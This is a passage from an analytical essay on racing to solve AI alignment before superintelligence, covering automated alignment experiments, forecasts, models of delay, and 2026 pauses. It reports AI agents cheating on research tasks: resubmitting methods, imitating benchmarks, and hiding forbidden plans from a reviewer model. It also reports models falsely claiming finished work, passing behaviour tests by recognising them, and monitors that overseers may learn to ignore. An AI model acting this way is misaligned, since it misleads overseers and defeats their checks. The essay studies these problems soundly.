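- It does not withhold good work or sabotage the research.
- People can tell good alignment research from bad.
- It arrives in time, and the developer gives it enough computing power.
- Some achievable amount of expert work is enough to solve the problem.

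Carlsmith focuses on how to tell good research from bad, because developers struggle to train an AI for work they can't evaluate. Some alignment research only has to raise a score. Much of the rest is ordinary experimental science, where alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can read or change any part of a model and repeat the experiment immediately. Conceptual research, such as an argument that a new kind of system will be safe to build, is harder to judge because it has no score or quick test, and people have a poor record of settling such questions by debate. Carlsmith would automate the measurable and experimental work first, then use the results to help automate the conceptual work.

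### An experiment on ten measurable failures

Anthropic has supported several trials of automating the measurable part of alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy and other failures with little human help.

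*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most extensive trial. The paper also appeared under a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence better. In the trial, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

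| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
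| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and posted the result for the others to build on. Before each training run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger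 model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Each benchmark score worked like the performance gap recovered, measuring what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which a poor result on one benchmark lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and used another model to try to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

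According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the conversation tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise for, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the result depended on people having built several good benchmarks.

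### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

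Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents received a score after every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. First drafts often fail this way, and a researcher with a few more attempts might have fixed some of these ideas.

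The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If, for example, all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would overstate the true quality by about eight points. In the most striking published comparison, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and six human researchers closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over all their proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

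The experiment does support the division of labour that Chen and colleagues recommend, in which people choose what to measure, agents search through many methods, and people refine the promising ones. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960 in model time, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours, though computing for the training runs is extra. Good initial ideas seem to matter little when an agent can try so many. In 30 runs that began with a human idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

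This evidence bears on the test grade of "solved", which means good behaviour in tests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied failed mainly at deciding what evidence would answer a question, but here people had made that decision before the agents began. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which is closer to the situation that matters. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent in the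 released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise its score on this audit, while normal training has to cover far more than ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. A two-point gap also shows little about a superintelligence whose work its supervisors can't follow.

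### Proofs as a way to check the work

Irving's organisation, Resolution, is taking a mathematical approach instead of relying on benchmarks. It brings together researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

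According to Resolution, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The bet is that AI can do theoretical research faster than experimental research because a computer can check a formal proof. This check provides a reliable score, and AI improves fastest at work that has one. A small team could ask AI for thousands of proofs and discard the invalid ones without reading them.

Resolution wants to prove theorems about training methods. One might state that, under certain assumptions, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but hopes to prove it for simplified learners and then bring developers' practice as close to the assumptions as possible. Success would count towards the oversight grade because the argument would cover behaviour that people can't check case by case.

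A proof checker can't verify that a theorem describes the real system. Suppose an AI proves that the honest side always wins a debate if it can find every flaw in its opponent's argument. The proof could be correct, but Barnes's debaters could not find every flaw, so the theorem would not have protected her judge. Or a theorem could show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, while actual training never reaches that strategy. Someone still has to notice such gaps, but this is easier than checking the whole argument, because a person can examine a page of assumptions more thoroughly than a thousand pages of reasoning.

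Resolution accepts this limit. It calls its future theories and proofs "toy", plans to test their predictions by experiment, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work even in a toy setting.

### Mistakes that look like results

Honest and capable AI systems could still mislead the people they help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Each step ends with an overall estimate of the chance that the new system is not pursuing a hidden aim. That estimate depends on deciding what the tests imply about untested situations and how to combine many pieces of evidence, and people are bad at judging either.

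Treating pieces of evidence as independent understates the risk of error when they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies find a system safe, and each had a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious problem. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all would miss the problem if it were false, the chance is at least 5 per cent. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would understate the danger by a factor of about half a million, even if every study was correct given its assumptions.

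Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make this worse. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but leaves those they miss. AI researchers may also make mistakes that a person would never make or think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples.

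Human research contains undetected errors too, and most sciences correct them through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in alignment the correction may come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Their reply is strong for the last steps before superintelligence but weaker for the early ones, when people can still withdraw a system that turns out to be misaligned and learn from the mistake.

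### Helpers that are misaligned themselves

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the AI systems doing the research sabotage it on purpose. Nobody has shown that current models do this, but they do cheat. Chen and colleagues examined the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a reported result.

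One reply is that AI helpers need not be perfectly aligned as long as people can catch them misbehaving, and that a human-level researcher is much easier to catch than a superintelligence. The 2.4 per cent figure supports this only in part, because it counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The evidence also comes mostly from small groups of agents. A study on Anthropic's research blog found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

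In the talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen points out that the amount people can read stays the same while the output of AI agents doing research grows. As an illustration, if 1,000 people oversee 10,000 agents, each person has ten to follow, and with 300,000 agents each has 300. Other models can summarise the work and raise alarms, but Lermen expects people to start dismissing the alarms after several false ones.

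### Whether capability research gains more

If AI speeds up alignment and capability research by the same factor, it doesn't change which finishes first. Lermen expects AI to speed up capability research more. A model can't pass a hard programming test without being able to program, but it can pass a test of good behaviour by recognising that it is being tested. Researchers also disagree about what alignment means, so they can't agree on how to score it.

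Irving thinks mistakes in capability research are easier to recover from than mistakes in aligning a superintelligence, which might leave nobody able to try again. A mistake in capability research tends to produce a weak system, and its makers eventually see that it is weak. While DeepMind was developing AlphaGo, for example, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself and then lost badly to a person. The team noticed, changed something and tried again.

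Lermen's audience offered two replies. The first was that some alignment problems may be hard mainly because few people are good enough at mathematics, and these could suddenly become easy for AI. The second was that alignment has far fewer researchers, so the same number of AI helpers would multiply its workforce by more.

The second reply depends on how a developer divides its AI researchers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 people working on capabilities and 100 on alignment, and adds 10,000 AIs that are each as good as a person. If doubling a workforce makes progress 23 per cent faster, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI research, then splitting the AIs equally makes alignment research about 3.3 times as fast and capability research 1.7 times as fast. If only 5 per cent of the AIs work on alignment, alignment research goes 1.7 times as fast and capability research twice as fast.

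Lermen expects something like the smaller share, because a company that reserves half its computing power for safety will probably fall behind its rivals. His forecast therefore depends partly on competition, which companies or governments could change, as well as on how hard alignment is to measure.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares of MIRI has objected that some alignment research can't proceed in parallel, because one idea has to be understood before anyone can have the next, so adding researchers does little to speed it up. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people and AI might make progress in six months or a year if alignment needs only shallow mathematics, such as a good model of how a fast system reasons by rules of thumb. If it needs decades of deep theory, he said, there is probably not enough time. He hopes for shallow mathematics, because the field is at most about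 25 years old and few strong theorists have worked on it. A less hopeful researcher, quoted in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, expects most safety work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon and doubts that AI will speed up the team's own research much.

A simple formula shows how much the slow part matters. If a share s of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes k times as fast, then:

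overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Suppose alignment would take ten years at the present pace, 30 per cent of the work can't be sped up, and AI does the rest 50 times as fast (all illustrative figures). The part that can't be sped up takes 3 years and the rest takes about seven weeks. Alignment would then take about 3.1 years, which is 3.2 times as fast as the present pace.

| Share that can't go faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 50 times as fast | Time for ten years of work |
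|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 2.4 months |
| 5% | 14.5 | 8 months |
| 10% | 8.5 | 14 months |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.1 years |
| 70% | 1.4 | 7.1 years |

More computing power soon makes little difference if some of the research can't be sped up. If the research would otherwise take ten years and 30 per cent of the work can't be sped up, making the rest go 500 times as fast instead of 50 saves only about six and a half weeks. Reducing that 30 per cent to 20 saves almost a year.

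The best reply to Soares is that an AI that thinks faster than a person can also speed up work that must happen in sequence. Suppose 60 per cent of the work can be done in parallel and goes 50 times as fast, 30 per cent is a chain of ideas that a fast thinker completes ten times as fast, and 10 per cent is waiting that nobody can shorten. The work as a whole then goes about seven times as fast, and ten years of work takes 17 months. This reply works only if AI can have the ideas in question, which existing experiments have not tested.

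The time experiments take may be the harder limit to overcome. Chen and colleagues could test about 150 methods per failure because each needed only half an hour of training. They warn that worse failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days, and only after many long runs. If each trial took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to test 150 methods, compared with two days in the experiment. Running all 150 at once would take a week, but then no trial could build on the results of another. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can reserve the long trials for the most promising ones.

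## Comparing the two dates and what a delay would buy

Forecasters have published many dates for powerful AI and almost none for alignment. Many of the AI dates are for something less than superintelligence, so the comparison has to start with what each forecast is about.

### What each forecaster is predicting

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would keep using for programming even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasts two later milestones. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.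 Superintelligence comes after these, and the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"AGI" has no such fixed place in the order. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and people with good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines an AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system".

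Several individuals have given forecasts too. Irving gave his to 80,000 Hours, and Christiano gave his to Patel. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports forecasts by Ege Erdil and by Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures forecasts. Mowshowitz published his in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
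| FRI's experts | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May |
| Irving | Superintelligence | Most likely in 2 to 3 years | After June |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | November |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November |
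| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | November |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November |

FRI's experts give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050. They therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent, so 2050 is not the year by which they think it is as likely as not. FRI has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

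Irving's estimate of two to three years is a mode, the single most likely wait. He also takes seriously a wait of 10 or 20 years, which would make his median later than his mode. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts say superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year", and NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner thinks it could be 12 to 18 months away. These phrases describe how early it could arrive without giving odds, which blurs the difference between a possible date and the most likely one.

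The forecasts from Christiano and from Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. This makes them the right kind of forecast for estimating the effect of a delay. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene will already have given a later date, so adding a delay to that date would count the delay twice.

### Why forecasts moved in November

METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of such a speedup was below 4 per cent. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

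Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in how much each employee gets done. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23 per cent, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a company would need about six times as many researchers to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

The forecast relies heavily on this estimate from one company. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is the same throughout that range, its contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. One version of the AI Futures model already assumes 1.2 for May.

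Lifland and colleagues support the date with several simpler extrapolations, most of which give the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile ideas and experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods agree partly because they draw on the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent studies. Nobody knows whether research taste will keep improving in a straight line, and it was also what the agents lacked when Kirgis and colleagues had them attempt unpublished papers.

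The group's past revisions are another reason for wide margins. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's summer update made the dates only slightly earlier, and the November jump followed.

Recent AI results in mathematics give some independent support for shorter forecasts. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks the mathematical advances AI made possible in October surpassed those of the previous decade, and he asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude has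 proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, considers AI research much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis.

He may be right about the difficulty, but AI research often can't be checked the way a proof can. Christiano himself calls machine learning messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. Irving's short forecast depends on companies extending AI from checkable work to vaguer work. He expects them to do this by collecting data, and thinks models will get good at turning existing records of human work into training tasks. If the move to vaguer work takes longer than he expects, the wait could be nearer ten years.

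### The missing date for alignment

These forecasters judge whether alignment will be ready in time rather than giving a year for it, and they are mostly pessimistic. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. Patel summarizes Christiano as hoping that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Irving is a little more hopeful that two or three years could be enough if the mathematics turns out to be shallow.

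A predicted date for solving alignment would also be hard to check, because researchers mean different things by "solved". The alignment dates in the calculations below are therefore illustrative.

### A race with constant yearly chances

The simplest way to combine two uncertain dates is to give each event a fixed chance of happening in any year, however long people have already waited. Suppose the median wait is 10 years for superintelligence and 20 years for alignment. The yearly chances are then about 6.7 and 3.4 per cent. Superintelligence is twice as likely as alignment to arrive at any given moment, so it comes first two times in three. In general, if S is the median wait for superintelligence and A the median wait for alignment:

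chance that alignment comes first = S / (S + A)

With waits of 10 and 20 years, this gives 10/30, or 33 per cent.

Now suppose that superintelligence can't arrive for the first d years, while alignment research carries on as before. Alignment gets d years without competition, and if it isn't solved by then, the race starts from the same odds:

chance that alignment comes first = 1 − (A / (S + A)) × 2^(−d/A)

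A two-year delay raises the chance from 33 to 38 per cent, and a ten-year delay raises it to 53 per cent.

| Median wait for superintelligence | Median wait for alignment | No delay | 2-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| 3 years | 10 years | 23% | 33% | 62% |
| 3 years | 20 years | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| 3 years | 50 years | 6% | 8% | 18% |

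In this model, a delay of a given length reduces the chance of losing the race by a proportion that depends only on how fast alignment research goes. A two-year delay reduces it by about 7 per cent if the median time to solve alignment is 20 years, and by 13 per cent if the median is 10. A delay is therefore most valuable to people who think alignment is fairly close. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away should want a very long delay or a different approach.

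Christiano's forecast fits the same formula only roughly, because he doesn't claim that the chance stays constant from year to year. A constant one-in-three chance each year gives a median wait of about 1.7 years. If alignment has a median wait of 20 years, it would then come first only 8 per cent of the time.

### When the same AI moves both dates

In the model, the wait for superintelligence and the wait for solved alignment are independent, but AI systems good enough at research to shorten one would also shorten the other. Suppose alignment research keeps its ordinary pace until AI takes over AI research, then goes 3.2 times as fast until superintelligence arrives. This is the speed-up worked out earlier for research of which 30 per cent can't be accelerated.

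With the same 20-year median, a developer who enters that window without a solution has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one if the window lasts a year, 20 per cent if it lasts two years and 28 per cent if it lasts three. A faster intelligence explosion shortens the window, so the developer may have a great deal of AI help for only a very short time.

The timing of a delay also matters. On these figures, an extra year before the window opens gives alignment research about a 3.4 per cent chance of success, while an extra year inside it gives about 10 per cent. On this reasoning alone, a developer who could pause for only one year should wait until AI can do alignment research before pausing.

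### What the model leaves out

Research usually builds on earlier work, so the chance of success is unlikely to be the same every year. If superintelligence were five years away and alignment needed exactly six more years of work, a one-year delay would give researchers just enough time. If alignment needed 20 more years, the same delay would still leave them 14 years short. The constant-chance model averages over such cases, so its percentages don't show how much the effect of a delay depends on the amount of work left.

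It also assumes that someone will eventually solve alignment and that people will recognise the solution. A developer who mistakes good test results for the oversight grade would stop looking for a solution too soon.

Companies may not use an alignment solution even if one exists. Irving suspects that the training methods that work for alignment will be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He told 80,000 Hours that a company might accept a method that is 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause, but would find that hard in a race. So a pause of a few months could help even if researchers discovered nothing during it.

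A pause that stops developers from building or running the most capable models could also slow alignment research, because many experiments need those models. If alignment research went at half speed throughout a ten-year delay, the chance of solving alignment before superintelligence is built would rise from 33 to 44 per cent, instead of to 53 per cent with research at full speed.

A superintelligence built before alignment is solved might still turn out to be well behaved, so the chance that superintelligence comes first is not the same as the chance of catastrophe.

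### How much a pause delays depends on what it stops

A two-year pause delays superintelligence by two years only if it stops everything that brings superintelligence closer. At the growth rates used earlier, computing power for the largest run grows 5x a year and better algorithms contribute a further factor of 3, so effective compute grows 15x a year. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 59 per cent of that growth and algorithms for 41 per cent. If superintelligence arrives at some fixed level of effective compute (a large simplification), the delay from a two-year pause is as follows.

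| What stops for two years | What continues | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Chip production and algorithm research | None |
| Algorithm research | Growth of computing power | 0.8 years |
| Growth of computing power | Algorithm research | 1.2 years |
| Both | Use of existing models | 2 years |

The first row assumes that a developer can start the larger run the day the pause ends, with no loss of practice. But developers learn from each large run, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them, so even this pause would cause some delay.

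The middle rows depend on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, rather than 3x, stopping algorithm research gains 1.2 years and stopping the growth of computing power gains only 0.8. A limit on computing power would also slow algorithm research somewhat, because researchers need chips for experiments and the largest algorithmic gains seem to appear at large scale.

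Limits on compute have the advantage that chips and data centres are large, expensive and countable. They would do little if Byrnes is right that a new method needs only a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Even without a new method, effective compute growing at 3x a year would increase 243-fold during a five-year freeze on the size of the largest run.

Progress might also slow without anyone deciding to delay it, as electricity, money and chips run short. Christiano accepts that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but according to BetaKit he sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years.

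### Pauses and pacing in 2026

Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their models had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, while the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta held back its Muse model for months.

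A two-week delay gives alignment research very little extra time. In the model with waits of 10 and 20 years, such a delay raises the chance that alignment comes first by about a tenth of a percentage point. These pauses were useful because the companies could repair particular safeguards. Delaying a release also slows only the public's access, since the company can keep using the AI model for its own research.

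OpenAI's pause in late September went further. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also said it would stop running its most capable models with tools, which agents need to do research. People and weaker models could still continue to work on algorithms.

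Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for gaining an extra year or two. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can tell others how fast a company is moving, but the delay itself would have to come from the other two steps.

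An extra year or two could help a lot if it came while AI was speeding up alignment research. If that period would otherwise last one year, the delay raises the chance of success from about 10 per cent to 20 or 28 per cent. An earlier delay, while research goes at its ordinary pace, gives only a 3 to 7 per cent chance.

Mark Zuckerberg has called for all AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI. Unlike a cap on chips, this would limit the share of computing power used for research, not the total. It would also slow progress on algorithms, because companies could run fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers. But outsiders would need a way to tell the two uses apart, and revenue from customers would pay for more chips.

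Christiano wants companies to stop improving frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are good enough to continue. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Under his plan, data centres could keep growing and people could keep using existing models. This targets the algorithmic progress that a limit on chips misses, but it is harder to enforce, because a small group can test ideas on modest hardware and keep the results secret.

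### What governments could add

Irving describes three levels of government action. Any government can strengthen its own defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could also press companies to pause for a few months just before they train a dangerous model, so that they move people and chips from capability work to safety. The furthest step is a treaty between several countries to slow down together for longer.

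A treaty would need technical monitoring, human auditors and inspections, and it would not affect every company equally. Irving thinks people have to accept that. He points out that fewer than ten people, including heads of AI companies and national leaders, could probably agree on a slowdown. But he doesn't expect even a treaty to stop progress altogether, and he worries that superintelligence is close enough to arrive fairly soon anyway.

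Existing agreements are much weaker. The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). A treaty would need contacts like these, but they don't limit computing power or research. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about dates, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty.

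### What delay costs, and who would not stop

Delaying superintelligence could mean that people die of diseases it would have cured. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and that an unaligned one would kill all 8 billion people alive. A two-year delay would then lead to 120 million deaths. If the median wait is 10 years for superintelligence and 20 for alignment, the delay would also raise the chance that alignment comes first by about 4.5 percentage points, which would save about 360 million lives in expectation. The delay is worthwhile on these assumptions, and would be as long as an unaligned superintelligence had more than about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

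If the median wait for alignment is 100 years, however, the same delay saves only about 100 million lives and does more harm than good. The calculation ignores future generations, and including them would favour delay much more strongly. Even so, the case for a short delay depends on alignment researchers using the time well.

A delay may cost the economy less than it seems. Irving expects enormous growth from existing models even if all new training stopped, because companies have barely learned to use them. He thinks people would still be finding better uses after ten years. He admits that stronger models would do more, but he would rather have the extra time.

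A more serious objection is that rivals may keep working during the pause. Suppose half the yearly chance of superintelligence comes from developers who pause for two years and half from rivals who don't. The chance that alignment comes first then rises from 33 to about 35 per cent, instead of the 38 per cent expected if everyone pauses, so about half the benefit is lost. If the rivals are also less careful, the pause could make things worse. Christiano adds, in BetaKit's report, that holding back from using AI is risky while other companies and countries use it.

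Irving accepts that it is hard for one company to stop alone, but thinks a company that did could bring the others much closer to agreement. He says company heads don't want to hear this, and calls their insistence on acting only together "very convenient".

### The hardware-overhang argument

Some people have argued that developers should move quickly to avoid a hardware overhang. As long as the most capable AI needs nearly all the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of copies, and society has time to adjust. A pause would let chips pile up, and the first developer to resume could use them all at once.

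Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue in reply that moving quickly doesn't prevent the overhang, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same hardware. There is plenty of room for such savings, because a person runs on about 100 watts while a modern data centre draws as much power as a small city. The chips that trained a model can also become an overhang as soon as training ends.

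They also doubt that people would learn to build safe AIs from a rapid series of ever more capable ones, since some alignment research has to happen in sequence. They note that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more hardware. That is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but the argument could still be sound.

MIRI's reply is a strong answer to the case for racing, but it doesn't show that a pause avoids the problem. If only large training runs stop for two years, then at the growth rates above, the first developer to resume would suddenly have 225 times the effective compute, no later than without the pause. If algorithm research also stops but chips accumulate, the jump would be 25-fold.

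The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes pausing harmful on balance from the claim that it makes pausing less helpful than it first appears. The growth figures support the second claim, but establishing the first would require showing that the sudden jump does more harm than the extra time does good. The figures also suggest limiting chips as well as algorithms, and letting developers resume in steps, as a remedy.

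### Pausing now or saving the pause

If a year of delay is worth about three times as much once AI can do alignment research, there is a case for waiting until then to pause. Public support for a pause might also be stronger later. The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Christiano answers that a company might no longer be able to stop at that point. He expects a company that delays a very powerful system to have a good chance of losing it, or the methods behind it, to thieves. The thief would then carry on, and the company could not slow down even if it saw its own models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin,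 2026) therefore presents an early slowdown as a way to build the security and governance needed to stop later.

Waiting for the best moment to slow down also requires people to recognise it. Irving suspects that experts will still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligence, and he says the time to slow down is "now". Mowshowitz adds that a plan that assumes everything will happen in 2027, with no fallback if it takes longer, isn't good either.

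The calculation that favours a late pause assumes that developers can choose when to stop and be sure of stopping. Suppose a year's pause gives a 10 per cent chance of solving alignment if taken late and 3.4 per cent if taken early. If developers have less than about a one in three chance of carrying out the late pause, the early one is the better choice, even without counting how it might help make a later pause possible.

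## Estimating what human augmentation could deliver and when

If smarter people are to solve alignment, they must be ready to work on it before superintelligence is built. Any method that alters embryos requires waiting for the children to grow up. A child conceived at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and, after finishing a doctorate at 27, could start research in 2054. Methods that alter adults, or copy them into a computer, would avoid that wait, but nobody has shown that any of them makes a healthy person reason better.

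### How polygenic scores work

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and nearly all of them have tiny effects. To find them, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with the results. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighted by these estimates. Its accuracy is the share of the variance in IQ between people that it explains. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that share, so a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance has a correlation of only 0.22 with IQ.

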